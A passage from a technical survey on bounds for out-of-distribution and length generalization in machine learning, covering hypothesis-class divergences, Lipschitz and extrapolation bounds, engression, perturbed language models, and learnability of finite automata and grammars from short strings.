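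Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, apply the idea of a convex hull to distributions instead of points. Their training data come from several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and they define data outside the hull of these domains as out-of-distribution. Inside the hull, the test distribution is a mixture of the training domains, so its error rate is a weighted average of the error rates in those domains and cannot exceed the highest of them. This argument gives no bound outside the hull, where Zhang and colleagues found that more training data did not always reduce the error.

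### A divergence that depends on the hypothesis class

Total variation takes every possible set of strings into account, although many of these sets may be irrelevant to the functions that the learner can output. Shai Ben-David and others proposed a narrower measure in 2010, in work on learning from different domains. For a class H of yes-or-no functions, it is

d(P, Q) = 2 sup |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|,

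where the supremum is over all pairs h and h′ in H, and P(h ≠ h′) is the probability under P that the two functions disagree. We can estimate it from unlabelled strings.

To derive a bound from it, take any h* in H. Whenever h is wrong on a test string, either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree, so err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*). By the definition of d, Q(h ≠ h*) is at most P(h ≠ h*) + ½d(P, Q). And h and h* can disagree on a training string only if one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Together these give

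err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest possible value of err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*). The version that Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) quote in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* omits λ, which is safe if some function in H makes no errors under either distribution. In general λ is necessary. In the earlier example of reversed test labels, d is zero, but the two error rates of any function add up to 1, so λ is 1.

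When the training and test supports are disjoint, d depends on the class H. In the earlier example, training strings have an even number of b's and test strings have an odd number. If H contains only a function and its opposite, the two disagree on every string, so d is zero and the bound is as good as in training. But suppose H contains one function that tests whether the number of a's is even and another that tests whether the length is even. These agree on all training strings and disagree on all test strings, so d is 2 and the bound is at least 1.

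This can happen even with a simple class. Suppose H contains every function on the real line that outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the test inputs lie between 2 and 3. The functions with thresholds at 2 and 3 agree on every training input and disagree on almost every test input, so d is again 2. The bound is vacuous for any class that can change its outputs on the test strings without changing them on the training strings.

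| Measure | Value for disjoint supports | Can its error bound be below 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1, its maximum | No |
| KL divergence | infinite | No |
| Wasserstein distance | depends on how far apart the supports are | Yes, if the functions vary slowly |
| Classifier-based divergence | 0 to 2, depending on the class | Yes, if the class is restricted enough |

Zou and colleagues propose another measure, which ignores small shifts. They divide the set of labelled inputs into K cells, such that the model's loss at any point differs by at most ε from its loss at a training example in the same cell. If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test loss is at most

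training loss + MD + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n),

where n is the number of training examples and also of labelled test examples, and D adds up, over all cells, the difference between the fractions of training and test examples in the cell. A shift within a cell leaves D at zero, even if the supports are disjoint. With 100 cells, 100,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.12. However, ε covers the loss at test points, so a small ε already assumes that the model stays accurate near its training examples. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute ε without access to the test distribution. For a network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, they bound it using the curvature of the training loss, under additional smoothness assumptions.

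### The bound for functions that vary slowly

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let the model h and the true function f have Lipschitz constants L_h and L_f, and let x be a training input at a distance δ from a new input x′. Moving from x to x′ changes the model's output by at most L_hδ and the correct output by at most L_fδ. The gap between the two can therefore grow by at most the sum of these changes:

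|h(x′) − f(x′)| ≤ |h(x) − f(x)| + (L_h + L_f)δ.

If the error at x is 0.01, the Lipschitz constants are 2 and 1, and the distance is 0.1, the error at x′ is at most 0.31. The bound holds for every training input x, so we can choose the x that gives the lowest bound. If both constants equal K and the training error is zero, the bound is 2Kδ, the same limit given earlier for how much two functions that agree on the support can disagree elsewhere. The largest such disagreement is the extrapolation uncertainty.

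The bound also has an average version. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the smallest average distance between paired strings, over all ways of pairing training strings drawn from P with test strings drawn from Q. Averaging the bound over the best pairing shows that the model's average error under Q is at most its average error under P plus (L_h + L_f)W(P, Q). For example, if outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average training error is 0.01 and the two constants add up to 0.05 per edit, then the average error on test strings with five extra tokens is at most 0.26. With 20 extra tokens, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

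L_h is a property of the trained model, so one can in principle calculate it or at least bound it. L_f is a property of the task, and training data from the support cannot establish its value elsewhere. Arjovsky argues that an assumption that is too strong does not hold in real problems, while one that is too weak has no practical consequences. Here, assuming a small L_f gives a useful bound that may be false, and assuming a very large one gives a safe but vacuous bound.

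### Why parity defeats the bound

For binary strings of a fixed length, let f be 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one token changes the answer, so L_f is 1 under the Hamming distance. Even if the model is perfect in training, the pointwise bound for a new string one change away from a training string is at least 0 + (L_h + 1) × 1. This is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous even at the smallest nonzero distance.

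For parity, the errors that the bound allows can actually occur. If all training strings have an even number of 1s, the function that always outputs 0 fits the data perfectly and has a Lipschitz constant of zero. It is wrong on every out-of-support string, even though each is one change away from a training string.

The problem affects every yes-or-no task on strings. If f is not constant, we can turn a string with the answer 0 into one with the answer 1 by changing one token at a time, and at some step the answer flips. The Lipschitz constant of f under the Hamming distance is therefore 1. Two different strings are at least one change apart, so W(P, Q) is at least TV(P, Q), and the Wasserstein bound is never lower than the total variation bound. The Lipschitz constant can be smaller only on a restricted set of strings in which those with different answers are always several changes apart.

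Parity differs from easier tasks in that changing any one token of any string flips the answer, so no string has a region around it where the answer stays the same. Suppose instead that the task is to decide whether a string of 101 binary tokens has more 1s than 0s. If a training string has 80 1s, its answer remains correct for every string within 29 changes, since at least 51 1s are left. A bound that uses how fast f varies near a given training string can therefore cover a large region in this task, provided that the model's output is also stable there.

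### The Lipschitz constant of a transformer

For a plain feedforward network, the weights give an upper bound on L_h, because the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of ten layers at most doubles the distance between two inputs, the network's constant is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The true value may be much smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known.

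Transformers also contain self-attention, in which each position receives a weighted average of vectors from positions in the string. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the standard form, dot-product attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The weights depend on the inputs, and a change in the weights moves the average more when the other inputs are far apart.

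An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows the effect. Suppose the inputs are 0, −100 and 100, and the weight of input xⱼ in the output at position i is proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). At the first position, x₁ is 0, so all three weights are equal and the output is 0. If x₁ increases to 0.01, the weights of −100 and 100 become proportional to e⁻¹ and e, and the output rises to about 57.5. The output changes about 5,750 times as much as the input. If the other inputs are −1,000 and 1,000 and x₁ rises to 0.001, the ratio is about 575,000. Kim and colleagues show that the rate of change at zero grows with the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit.

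If the inputs stay within a fixed range, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the range. This case is relevant to language models because token embeddings come from a finite table. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describe explicit bounds from later work that hold within a ball around a given input or around zero. One of these bounds improves on an earlier one by a factor of about √n for a string of n tokens, or about 100 for 10,000 tokens. The bounds still grow with the length of the string and the size of the inputs.

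Kim and colleagues also propose L2 attention, whose weights depend on the squared distance between vectors instead of their dot product. It has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs if each attention head uses the same matrix to compute its queries and keys, the two sets of vectors it compares. For N tokens, their upper bound grows as log N if we measure a change by its largest coordinate, and as √N log N if we use Euclidean distance. With the model's parameters fixed, going from 1,000 to a million tokens raises the Euclidean bound by a factor of about 70.

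All these constants apply to pairs of inputs of the same length. A bound for strings longer than the training strings would also need a distance between strings of different lengths and a limit on how much an extra token can change the output.

### Intervals that widen with distance

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, replace the fixed Lipschitz constant with limits taken from the data. They assume that the true function, which has real-valued inputs, is nowhere steeper in any direction than it is somewhere on the support. For one input variable with a support from a to b, let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes of f between a and b. At any x above b,

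f(b) + m(x − b) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) + M(x − b).

The width of this interval is (M − m)(x − b), so it grows with the distance and with the variation in the slope. For a straight line, m equals M and the width is zero. For the sine function on [0, 2π], the slopes run from −1 to 1. At a distance of 3 beyond 2π, the interval runs from −3 to 3, which contains the true value of 0.14 but is wider than the function's range of −1 to 1. The assumption also rules out the rival f + c, because a jump at the edge of the support is steeper than any slope inside it.

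The interval can miss the true value if the assumption is false. For example, the slope of x² ranges from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, so the interval at x = 2 runs from 1 to 3, but the true value is 4. Pfister and Bühlmann also allow the assumption to apply to higher derivatives. The second derivative of x² is always 2, so applying the assumption to second derivatives shrinks the interval at x = 2 to the single point 4. Data from the support cannot show which derivatives stay within the same limits outside it.

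With several input variables, each point in the support gives an upper and a lower limit, and the method keeps the tightest ones. Pfister and Bühlmann warn that the distance to the nearest sample can be misleading. If f depends only on the first variable, changing the others does not widen the interval, however far this moves the input from the data. They therefore propose to measure extrapolation by the width of the interval divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A score above 1 means the uncertainty due to extrapolation is larger than the noise, and a score of 0 means the data and the assumption determine the value of f.

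Predicting the middle of the interval minimises the largest possible mean squared error. The method can also give prediction intervals. A 90% interval, for example, runs from the lower limit for the 5% quantile to the upper limit for the 95% quantile. If both quantiles satisfy the assumption, this interval contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90% at every input, inside or outside the support. In practice, one has to estimate the limits from data, and the guarantee then holds only for large samples. Derivatives with respect to tokens don't exist, so for strings the method applies only to numerical features such as length, or to embeddings.

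### How much extrapolation amplifies small errors

Stronger assumptions about the form of f can identify it everywhere, but small training errors may still become very large. In *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, Hay and Sharon (2024) expect the error to grow exponentially outside the sampled region if we know only how regular the function is. They instead consider functions that are combinations of d known basis functions, such as the powers of x up to some degree.

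For example, eleven exact values determine a polynomial of degree at most 10, but approximate values may leave large errors outside the interval they come from. The tenth Legendre polynomial stays between −1 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, but equals 8,097,453 at x = 3. If a model differs from the truth by a millionth of this polynomial, its error is at most 0.000001 between −1 and 1 but about 8 at x = 3.

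Hay and Sharon quantify this amplification with a condition number, κ. The error over a region is the square root of the integral of the squared difference between f and the model. If the basis functions are orthogonal on the training region, the error on the extrapolation region is at most √κ times the training error, where κ = dM/m and d is the number of basis functions. M is the largest integral of any squared basis function over the extrapolation region, and m is the smallest over the training region.

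This bound can be much too high. In *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, Hay and Sharon (2026) replace κ with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. To build the matrix, they scale the basis functions to size 1 on the training region and integrate the product of each pair over the extrapolation region. The new bound is never higher than the old one and is tight, meaning some error in the class reaches it. For straight lines with a training region from −1 to 1 and an extrapolation region from 2 to 4, κ is 56 and the eigenvalue is about 29. Taking square roots, the error can grow by a factor of up to 7.5 under the old bound and up to 5.4 under the new one.

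Hay and Sharon also give a probabilistic version, which assumes that the direction of the error (the relative sizes of its coefficients) is uniformly random. If one eigenvalue dominates and there are 100 basis functions, then with 95% probability the squared error grows by at most about 4% of the worst-case factor. However, a model's errors may have a systematic direction, in which case this probability does not apply.

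Another way to limit the error is to use an anchor, a function known to lie within some distance r of f on the extrapolation region. A physical simulation with a proven error limit could serve as one. If a model's prediction is further than r from the anchor, Hay and Sharon replace it with the closest function that is within r. They prove that this correction always reduces the error on the extrapolation region. For example, if r is 1 and the correction moves the prediction by 3, the error falls by at least 2.6 and at most 3. The value of r must come from knowledge about the extrapolation region or from a bound such as the condition number, which again assumes that f belongs to the known class.

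### Choosing a distance

The same task can be easy to bound under one distance and impossible under another. If we measure the distance between two pairs of numbers by the total change in their values, their sum changes by at most that distance, so addition has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If we instead use the Hamming distance, which counts the digits that differ, a distance of 1 between ten-digit numbers can change the sum by 8 billion.

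Even the better distance is of little use far from the data if we assume only a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a model has learned addition perfectly on numbers of up to nine digits and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The pair (5 billion, 5 billion) is about 8 billion from the nearest training pair, so the bound allows an error of 16 billion on a correct sum of 10 billion. Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption gives the exact sum for the same pair, because the slopes of addition are constant. But it is a much stronger claim about the task, because it rules out changes of slope.

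For parity, we could define the distance between two strings as 0 if their numbers of 1s are both odd or both even, and as 1 otherwise. The pointwise bound would then apply at any length if the training data contained both kinds of string and the model also varied slowly with this distance. But computing this distance requires solving the task. An embedding distance has a milder form of the same problem, since inserting the word "not" may barely move a sentence's vector while reversing the correct answer. Experiments can show whether errors tend to grow with such a distance, but a bound outside the support of the training data requires assuming that the correct output varies slowly with the distance there.

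## How far can language models that agree on the training data disagree elsewhere?

A Lipschitz bound limits how far two functions can separate outside the support by limiting their slopes. Random noise in the training outputs can sometimes limit this separation without a bound on the slopes. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) shows that this depends on where the noise enters.

### Noise that reveals values outside the support

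Let f be an increasing function, and suppose that all training inputs lie between 5 and 10. Most regression models add the noise η after the function, so that Y = f(X) + η. An output at x = 10 is then f(10) plus an error, and carries no information about f(11). Shen and Meinshausen instead consider Y = f(X + η), where the noise shifts the input before f acts on it. If η is uniform between −2 and 2, the outputs at x = 10 are values of f at points between 8 and 12, and about half of those points lie beyond the largest training input.

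The learner is not given η, so it has to infer which point produced each output. Suppose f(x) = x². The median of the noise is zero and f is increasing, so the median output at each x is f(x), which determines f between 5 and 10. At x = 7, the 90th percentile of the outputs is 73.96. This equals f(8.6), so the 90th percentile of the noise must be 1.6. At x = 10, the 90th percentile of the outputs is 134.56, which must therefore be f(11.6). The other percentiles determine the rest of f up to 12.

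Shen and Meinshausen prove a general version. If f is smooth, nonlinear and strictly monotone, the noise is symmetric with a maximum of η_max, and the model is otherwise correct, then the training distribution determines f as far as η_max beyond the largest training input. A larger η_max therefore allows extrapolation further out, and if the noise is unbounded, the training distribution determines f everywhere. With finite data, however, few outputs come from distant points. If the noise is standard normal, only about one output in 3.5 million at x = 10 comes from a point above 15.

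The argument requires comparing percentiles, so it doesn't apply to a learner that fits only the mean or the median. Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, trains a neural network with random noise as an extra input to match the whole distribution of outputs at each x. Suppose the slope of f is known to lie between 0 and L. Two functions that fit the medians on the support can differ by up to Lδ at a distance δ from it. Two functions fitted by engression can differ by at most L(δ − η_max), and not at all when δ is below η_max. For L = 3, η_max = 2 and δ = 5, the two limits are 15 and 9. Without a limit on the slope, functions fitted by median regression can differ by any amount at every distance from the support.

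Shen and Meinshausen also trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the input values. Across ten random starts and several network depths, predictions from ordinary regression varied widely beyond the training range, while predictions from engression stayed accurate for some distance before they began to diverge.

### A measure of disagreement for language models

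Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, apply this approach to text. They consider a class of language models, each of which gives a probability distribution P(·|x) over the next token after a prefix x. Two models agree on the support if they give identical distributions after every prefix in it. The extrapolation uncertainty of the class at a distance δ is

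U(δ) = sup TV(P(·|x′), P′(·|x′)),

where the supremum is over all prefixes x′ within δ of the support and all pairs P and P′ in the class that agree on the support. TV is the total variation distance, so U(δ) lies between 0 and 1. The distance between prefixes can be the Hamming distance.

If the class contains every possible model, U(δ) is 1 at the smallest nonzero distance, because one model can assign probability 1 to "cat" as the next token while another assigns probability 1 to "dog". Cen and colleagues call a class extrapolable if U(δ) is zero for every δ. They show that U(0) is always zero and that U never decreases as δ grows. There are only finitely many prefixes of a given length, so U rises in steps (it is right-continuous) and reaches a final value, the global extrapolation uncertainty.

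Cen and colleagues define the support as the set of prefixes that occurred in training, but their theorems hold for any set of prefixes, including the support of the training distribution.

### Perturbing the prefix

Their procedure adds a random step before each prediction. A perturber T turns the prefix x into an altered prefix z with probability T(z|x), and an ordinary language model, the base model, predicts the next token from z. In their main version, the perturber picks a few tokens, finds synonyms for them and inserts these at random positions. The alteration resembles noise before the function, and the random choice of the next token resembles noise after it. On average over the alterations, the perturbed model's prediction is

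Σ T(z|x) P(·|z),

where the sum is over all altered prefixes z. Data augmentation also alters training text, but it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. Cen and colleagues alter the prompt too, with a fresh alteration for every token that the model generates.

Averaging limits disagreement at a new prefix x′ when its altered versions resemble those of a training prefix x. Suppose two perturbed models agree at x, and the total variation distance between T(·|x) and T(·|x′) is τ. Moving from x to x′ takes probability τ away from some altered prefixes and gives it to others. In the worst case, the base models disagree completely on both groups but in opposite directions, so the perturbed models can differ by at most 2τ at x′. Cen and colleagues call this theorem robustness, and it holds for any base models.

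To calculate τ, they consider a perturber that replaces each token with probability β by a random draw from a fixed distribution. Take two prefixes that differ in δ positions, and apply the same coin tosses and the same replacement tokens to both. The altered versions are identical whenever the perturber replaces all δ of the differing tokens, which has probability β^δ. Hence τ is at most 1 − β^δ, which is at most (1 − β)δ, and

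U(δ) ≤ 2(1 − β)δ.

With β = 0.9, this bound is 0.6 at three changed tokens and vacuous from five. The sharper version from the proof, 2(1 − β^δ), is 0.54 at three and vacuous from seven. Both require heavy perturbation, since a perturber with β = 0.9 leaves on average only two original tokens in a prefix of 20. If β is ½ or less, the bound is vacuous even for a single changed token.

### Contraction and adaptivity

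Cen and colleagues also compare the perturbed class with its base class. Let α be the largest total variation distance between T(·|x) and T(·|x′) over all pairs of prefixes. Under an extra assumption, they prove that the global uncertainty of the perturbed class is at most 2α times that of the base class. This bound, which they call contractivity, guarantees an improvement when α is below ½.

For token replacement among the last ℓ tokens, the stated bound is α ≤ (1 − β)ℓ. With ten tokens, β must then exceed 0.95. The sharper bound requires β¹⁰ > ½, or β above about 0.933, so the perturber must replace the entire prefix more than half the time.

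The stated bound on α also has a gap, because its proof assumes the perturber can replace tokens at any position, not just the last ℓ. If the perturber never replaces the first token, two prefixes that begin with different tokens always have different altered versions, so α is 1 and the contraction bound is useless. The robustness bound fails in the same way for a new prefix that differs from every training prefix before the last ℓ tokens. Both results therefore need ℓ to be the full length of the prefix. For 256 tokens, the maximum length in the paper's training runs, contraction requires β above 0.998, or above 0.997 with the sharper bound.

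The extra assumption is that if two perturbed models agree on the support, their base models agree there too. Under this assumption, the perturbed class is extrapolable if the base class is, a result that Cen and colleagues call adaptivity. If two perturbed models agree on the support, so do their base models. Extrapolability then makes the base models agree everywhere, so their averages, which are the perturbed models, also agree everywhere.

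But averaging can hide a difference between base models. Suppose that a prefix is a single token, a or b, that only a is in the support, and that the perturber replaces the token with b half the time. One base model predicts a with probability 0.6 after a and 0.4 after b, and another has these two probabilities swapped. Once perturbed, both predict a with probability 0.5 after a, so they agree on the support. After b the replacement changes nothing, so the first still gives 0.4 and the second 0.6. The class of these two base models is extrapolable, since no two different models in it agree on the support, but the perturbed class has an uncertainty of 0.2.

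This is a counterexample to a claim by Cen and colleagues that token replacement satisfies the assumption if the replacements come from outside the support. Their supplement has a sounder condition for base models whose token probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, provided that the average features of the perturbed training prefixes vary in enough directions. Language models normally turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which is not linear.

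### A perturber that makes every class extrapolable

A stronger theorem shows that uncertainty is zero for any base class if every new prefix x′ has a training prefix x with T(·|x′) = T(·|x). The perturbed model then makes the same prediction after both prefixes, so any two models that agree at x also agree at x′. Together with adaptivity, this gives what Cen and colleagues call double robustness, since either a suitable base class or a suitable perturber is enough.

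For example, they suggest grouping all prefixes by meaning and drawing the altered prefix from a distribution that depends only on the group. One training prefix from each group would then determine the predictions for all the others. For parity, two groups and two training strings would be enough, but as with the parity-based distance, grouping the strings would already solve the task.

Cen and colleagues call the condition mild, but their own perturbers do not generally satisfy it. Token replacement with β below 1 sometimes leaves original tokens in place, so different prefixes always have different distributions of altered versions. Synonym insertion keeps every original token.

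### Agreement without correctness

The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to ignore the prefix. If T draws the altered prefix from the same distribution whatever x is, each perturbed model gives every prompt the same next-token probabilities, whether the prompt is "The capital of France is" or "Two plus two is". Two such models that agree on a single training prefix therefore agree everywhere, so the class is extrapolable, although no model in it is useful. A class with only one model is also extrapolable, however bad that model is.

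Extrapolation uncertainty therefore measures how much models in a class can disagree with one another, not how wrong they can be. But if the class contains the true next-token distribution, an assumption called realizability, then any model that matches the truth on the support differs from it by at most U(δ) at a distance δ, and is correct there if U(δ) is zero.

For a perturbed class, realizability is a strong claim about language. The bound on τ also limits how much a single perturbed model can change its prediction between two prefixes. With β = 0.9, changing one token can change the next-token distribution by at most 0.1. If the correct probability of "cold" is 0.9 after "The opposite of hot is" and zero after "The opposite of up is", any such model is wrong by at least 0.4 after at least one of these prompts, even if both are in the training data. Raising β makes the models agree more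 but makes it less likely that the true distribution is among them.

Shen and Meinshausen's theorem also assumes realizability, and they work out a case where that assumption fails. The training inputs take only two values, and the noise is added to the output of a quadratic function, whereas engression assumes it is added to the input. As the sample grows, engression converges to the straight line through the average outputs at those two inputs. If the true function is x + x² and the training inputs are 1 and 2, this line is 4x − 2, which gives 18 instead of 30 at x = 5. Refitting on new data would give almost the same line, so comparing the fits would not reveal the mistake.

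A trained network may also lie outside the class of models that a theorem covers. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) extends engression to new combinations, such as predicting the effect of two drugs together from data on each drug alone. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann acknowledge that their neural-network implementation does not explicitly enforce all the assumptions of their theory, and that the same is true of the original engression software.

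Exact agreement on the support is also a strong condition. *ANGLE* (2026), a version of engression for outputs that are angles, uses analytic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point. Two such functions that agree on an interval agree on the whole connected region where they are defined. But training produces only approximate agreement, and analytic functions that differ slightly on the support can differ greatly outside it, as the polynomials in the Legendre example do.

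In practice, one can train several models and measure how much they disagree. This gives at most a lower limit on the uncertainty of the class, because a few trained models are unlikely to include the pair that disagrees most. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses differences in meaning between several language models' answers as part of an uncertainty score. According to the paper, the score can be too low if the models share similar training data or architectural biases. Disagreement also doesn't always indicate error, because an open-ended question can have several correct answers. If a question has only one correct answer, disagreement does show that at least one model is wrong, though models can also agree on a wrong answer.

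### Experiments with perturbed models

Cen and colleagues first tested their procedure on an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it. They drew the transition probabilities at random for vocabularies of 50 to 800 tokens and generated 500 training sequences of up to ten tokens. A small neural network estimated the transition probabilities, and they measured its average error on token pairs missing from the training data over 100 repetitions. Compared with ordinary training, perturbation reduced this error more as the vocabulary grew, and stronger perturbation helped more.

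This result is weak evidence about extrapolation. The random transition probabilities are all positive, so the missing pairs are rare but still within the distribution's support. To imitate synonyms, Cen and colleagues chose substitutes that were likely to follow the previous token and precede the next one, apparently using the true transition probabilities. If so, the perturbed training data contained information about missing pairs that the ordinary training data did not. They also scored the network without perturbing its input, so the simulation tests a form of data augmentation, not the perturbed models in the theorems.

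For the tests on real text, three language models, OPT-125M, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-1.3B, were trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models then continued prefixes of 20 or 35 tokens with 80 new tokens. The main score was Mauve, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of human text; the best value is 1. The table gives the scores for ordinary training first, then those for perturbation.

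| Test text | OPT-125M | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (held-out part) | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| WikiText-103 (more Wikipedia) | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| WebText (web pages) | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Perturbation also had a higher Mauve score than four other training methods in every case except GPT-2 on WebText, where the best alternative scored 0.58. The standard errors were as large as 0.048, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the generated text shares with the human continuation, rose by only 0.01 to 0.03.

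The gains also appear on text similar to the training data. For GPT-2, the gain was 0.15 on the held-out part of WikiText-2, which comes from the same source as the training data, compared with 0.10 on WebText and 0.07 on WritingPrompts. Mauve compares whole collections of text, so a higher score does not show that the model's prediction after any particular prefix is closer to the truth.

In a further test with GPT-2 on WebText, altering prefixes both in training and in use brought a significant gain over the ordinary method, but altering them in only one of the two did not. This fits the view of Cen and colleagues that perturbation is part of the model and not just a way to get more data. The type of perturbation mattered less. At the intensity of their main experiments, replacing, deleting and inserting tokens gave Mauve scores of 0.664, 0.671 and 0.695, compared with about 0.50 without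 perturbation. They chose this intensity based on results on WebText, which was also one of the test sets, so the WebText scores may be somewhat too favourable.

The intensity was 0.025, so the perturber perturbed one token in 40. The theorems guarantee nothing useful at such a low intensity. If the perturber replaced each token with probability 0.025, the robustness bound for a single changed token would be 2 × 0.975 = 1.95. These bounds therefore cannot explain the measured gains.

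Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, replace the fixed perturber with a learned one, which adds a random vector to each token's numerical representation. Training adjusts how this vector depends on the context. In simulations with the same vocabulary sizes, the learned perturber had lower errors on unseen token pairs than the fixed one and was less sensitive to the choice of intensity. However, the simulated data came from a language with perturbations of the same kind, which favours the learned version. Cen, Gu and colleagues also prove that their estimates approach a set of parameter values at which the average gradient of the training objective is zero. This set can contain many different models, and the theorem does not guarantee that they agree outside the support.

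## Is there a training length after which all longer inputs are settled?

For length, we can ask for a stronger guarantee than a limit on disagreement. There may be a training length N at which only one function still fits the data, and that function determines the answer for every longer string. In the ideal case, the learner receives every string of up to N tokens with its correct label and returns a function that fits them all. This removes the problems of small samples, wrong labels and failed optimisation, and leaves the question of how large N must be.

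Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define a function's complexity as the size of its smallest description, such as the length of a program. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest length such that any two different functions of complexity up to c differ on some string of at most that length. It is always finite because only finitely many descriptions have size up to c. A learner that returns the simplest function fitting the data finds every target of complexity up to c once it has seen all strings of up to N(c) tokens, and no learner can do this with only shorter strings.

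### Success without a known stopping point

E. Mark Gold introduced the relevant notions of success in 1967. One is identification in the limit, where the learner may change its answer as N grows, but from some N onwards it must always return the target. The learner described earlier for goal A1, which works through a numbered list of functions, achieves this for any class whose descriptions a program can list. Chen and colleagues point out that such classes include finite automata, context-free grammars and the yes-or-no functions that finite-precision transformers can compute. As with A1, nobody can tell from the learner's answers when it has reached the target.

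Gold also defined a stricter notion, finite identification, in which the learner may answer "pass" but any function it returns must be correct. This is possible only if, for each target, the data on strings up to some length rule out every other function in the class. Even the class of all finite sets of strings fails this condition. If the target is the empty set, other sets in the class always fit the data too, as with the zero function in the earlier example, so the learner must either pass forever or risk a mistake.

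It helps if the user knows an upper limit c on the target's complexity. If a program can compute an upper bound on N(c), the learner gives no answer until the training strings reach that length, then returns the only function of complexity at most c that fits them. Chen and colleagues prove that finite identification with a known c is possible exactly when such a computable bound exists.

### Finite automata

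A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, q. It reads a string one token at a time, and the current state and the token determine the next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of its accepting states. For example, it needs two states to test whether a string has an even number of a's, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

If two automata with at most q states each differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most 2q − 2. To prove this, we sort the states of both automata, at most 2q in total, into groups. Two states share a group if no continuation of up to k tokens leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection. For k = 0, the groups are the accepting states and the rejecting states. (If one of these groups is empty, the automata give the same answer to every string.) Increasing k by one either splits a group or changes nothing. The groups at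 each step depend only on those at the previous step, so once a step changes nothing, no later step will either. The splitting starts from two groups and can produce at most 2q, so it ends by k = 2q − 2. If the two starting states still share a group at k = 2q − 2, the automata agree on all strings.

For q = 10 the bound is 18. A two-letter alphabet has 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 strings of up to 18 letters, including the empty string. There are about 10²³ ways to specify a ten-state automaton over two letters, but all those that fit the labels of these strings define the same function.

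The bound can't be lower when q is 2. A two-state automaton can accept only the empty string, and another can accept exactly the strings of even length. Both accept the empty string and reject "a" and "b", so they first differ at length 2.

If the target is known to be an automaton with at most two states, the labels of the seven binary strings of up to two letters are enough to determine parity at every length. Yet transformers generalise poorly to longer strings on this task. The automata bound does not apply to them because it assumes that the learner chooses among small automata. Transformers represent a different class of functions, some of which may be simpler than parity and still fit the short strings.

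### When a program can compute the bound

Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound on N(c) exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. As shown earlier, if we have a bound, the algorithm can compare the two functions on every string up to that length. Conversely, suppose we have such an algorithm. We list all descriptions of complexity up to c and set aside the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we check strings in order of length until we find one on which the two functions differ. This search always ends, and N(c) is the greatest length at which it ends for any pair.

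No algorithm can compute in advance how long the training strings must be for context-free grammars. Such a grammar generates strings by replacing symbols according to rules. For example, if the rules replace S by aSb or by nothing, the grammar generates the strings aⁿbⁿ. No algorithm can decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, even if each rule leaves at most one symbol to replace. Gold's learner still finds every grammar eventually, but without a computable bound on the length of the strings it needs.

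### A conjecture about short programs

To apply this theory to transformers, we need a description language in which the functions that transformers learn easily have short descriptions. RASP, which Weiss and others introduced in 2021, is a programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer. Its programs process all positions in parallel and have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, define a restricted version called RASP-L. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer strings on a task if

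- a single transformer can compute the correct next token at every length,
- a RASP-L program can do so too, and
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism: transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Training would then resemble the learner that returns the simplest fitting function. They also describe a setting where this rule correctly predicts a transformer's behaviour and the bias towards low-degree polynomials does not.

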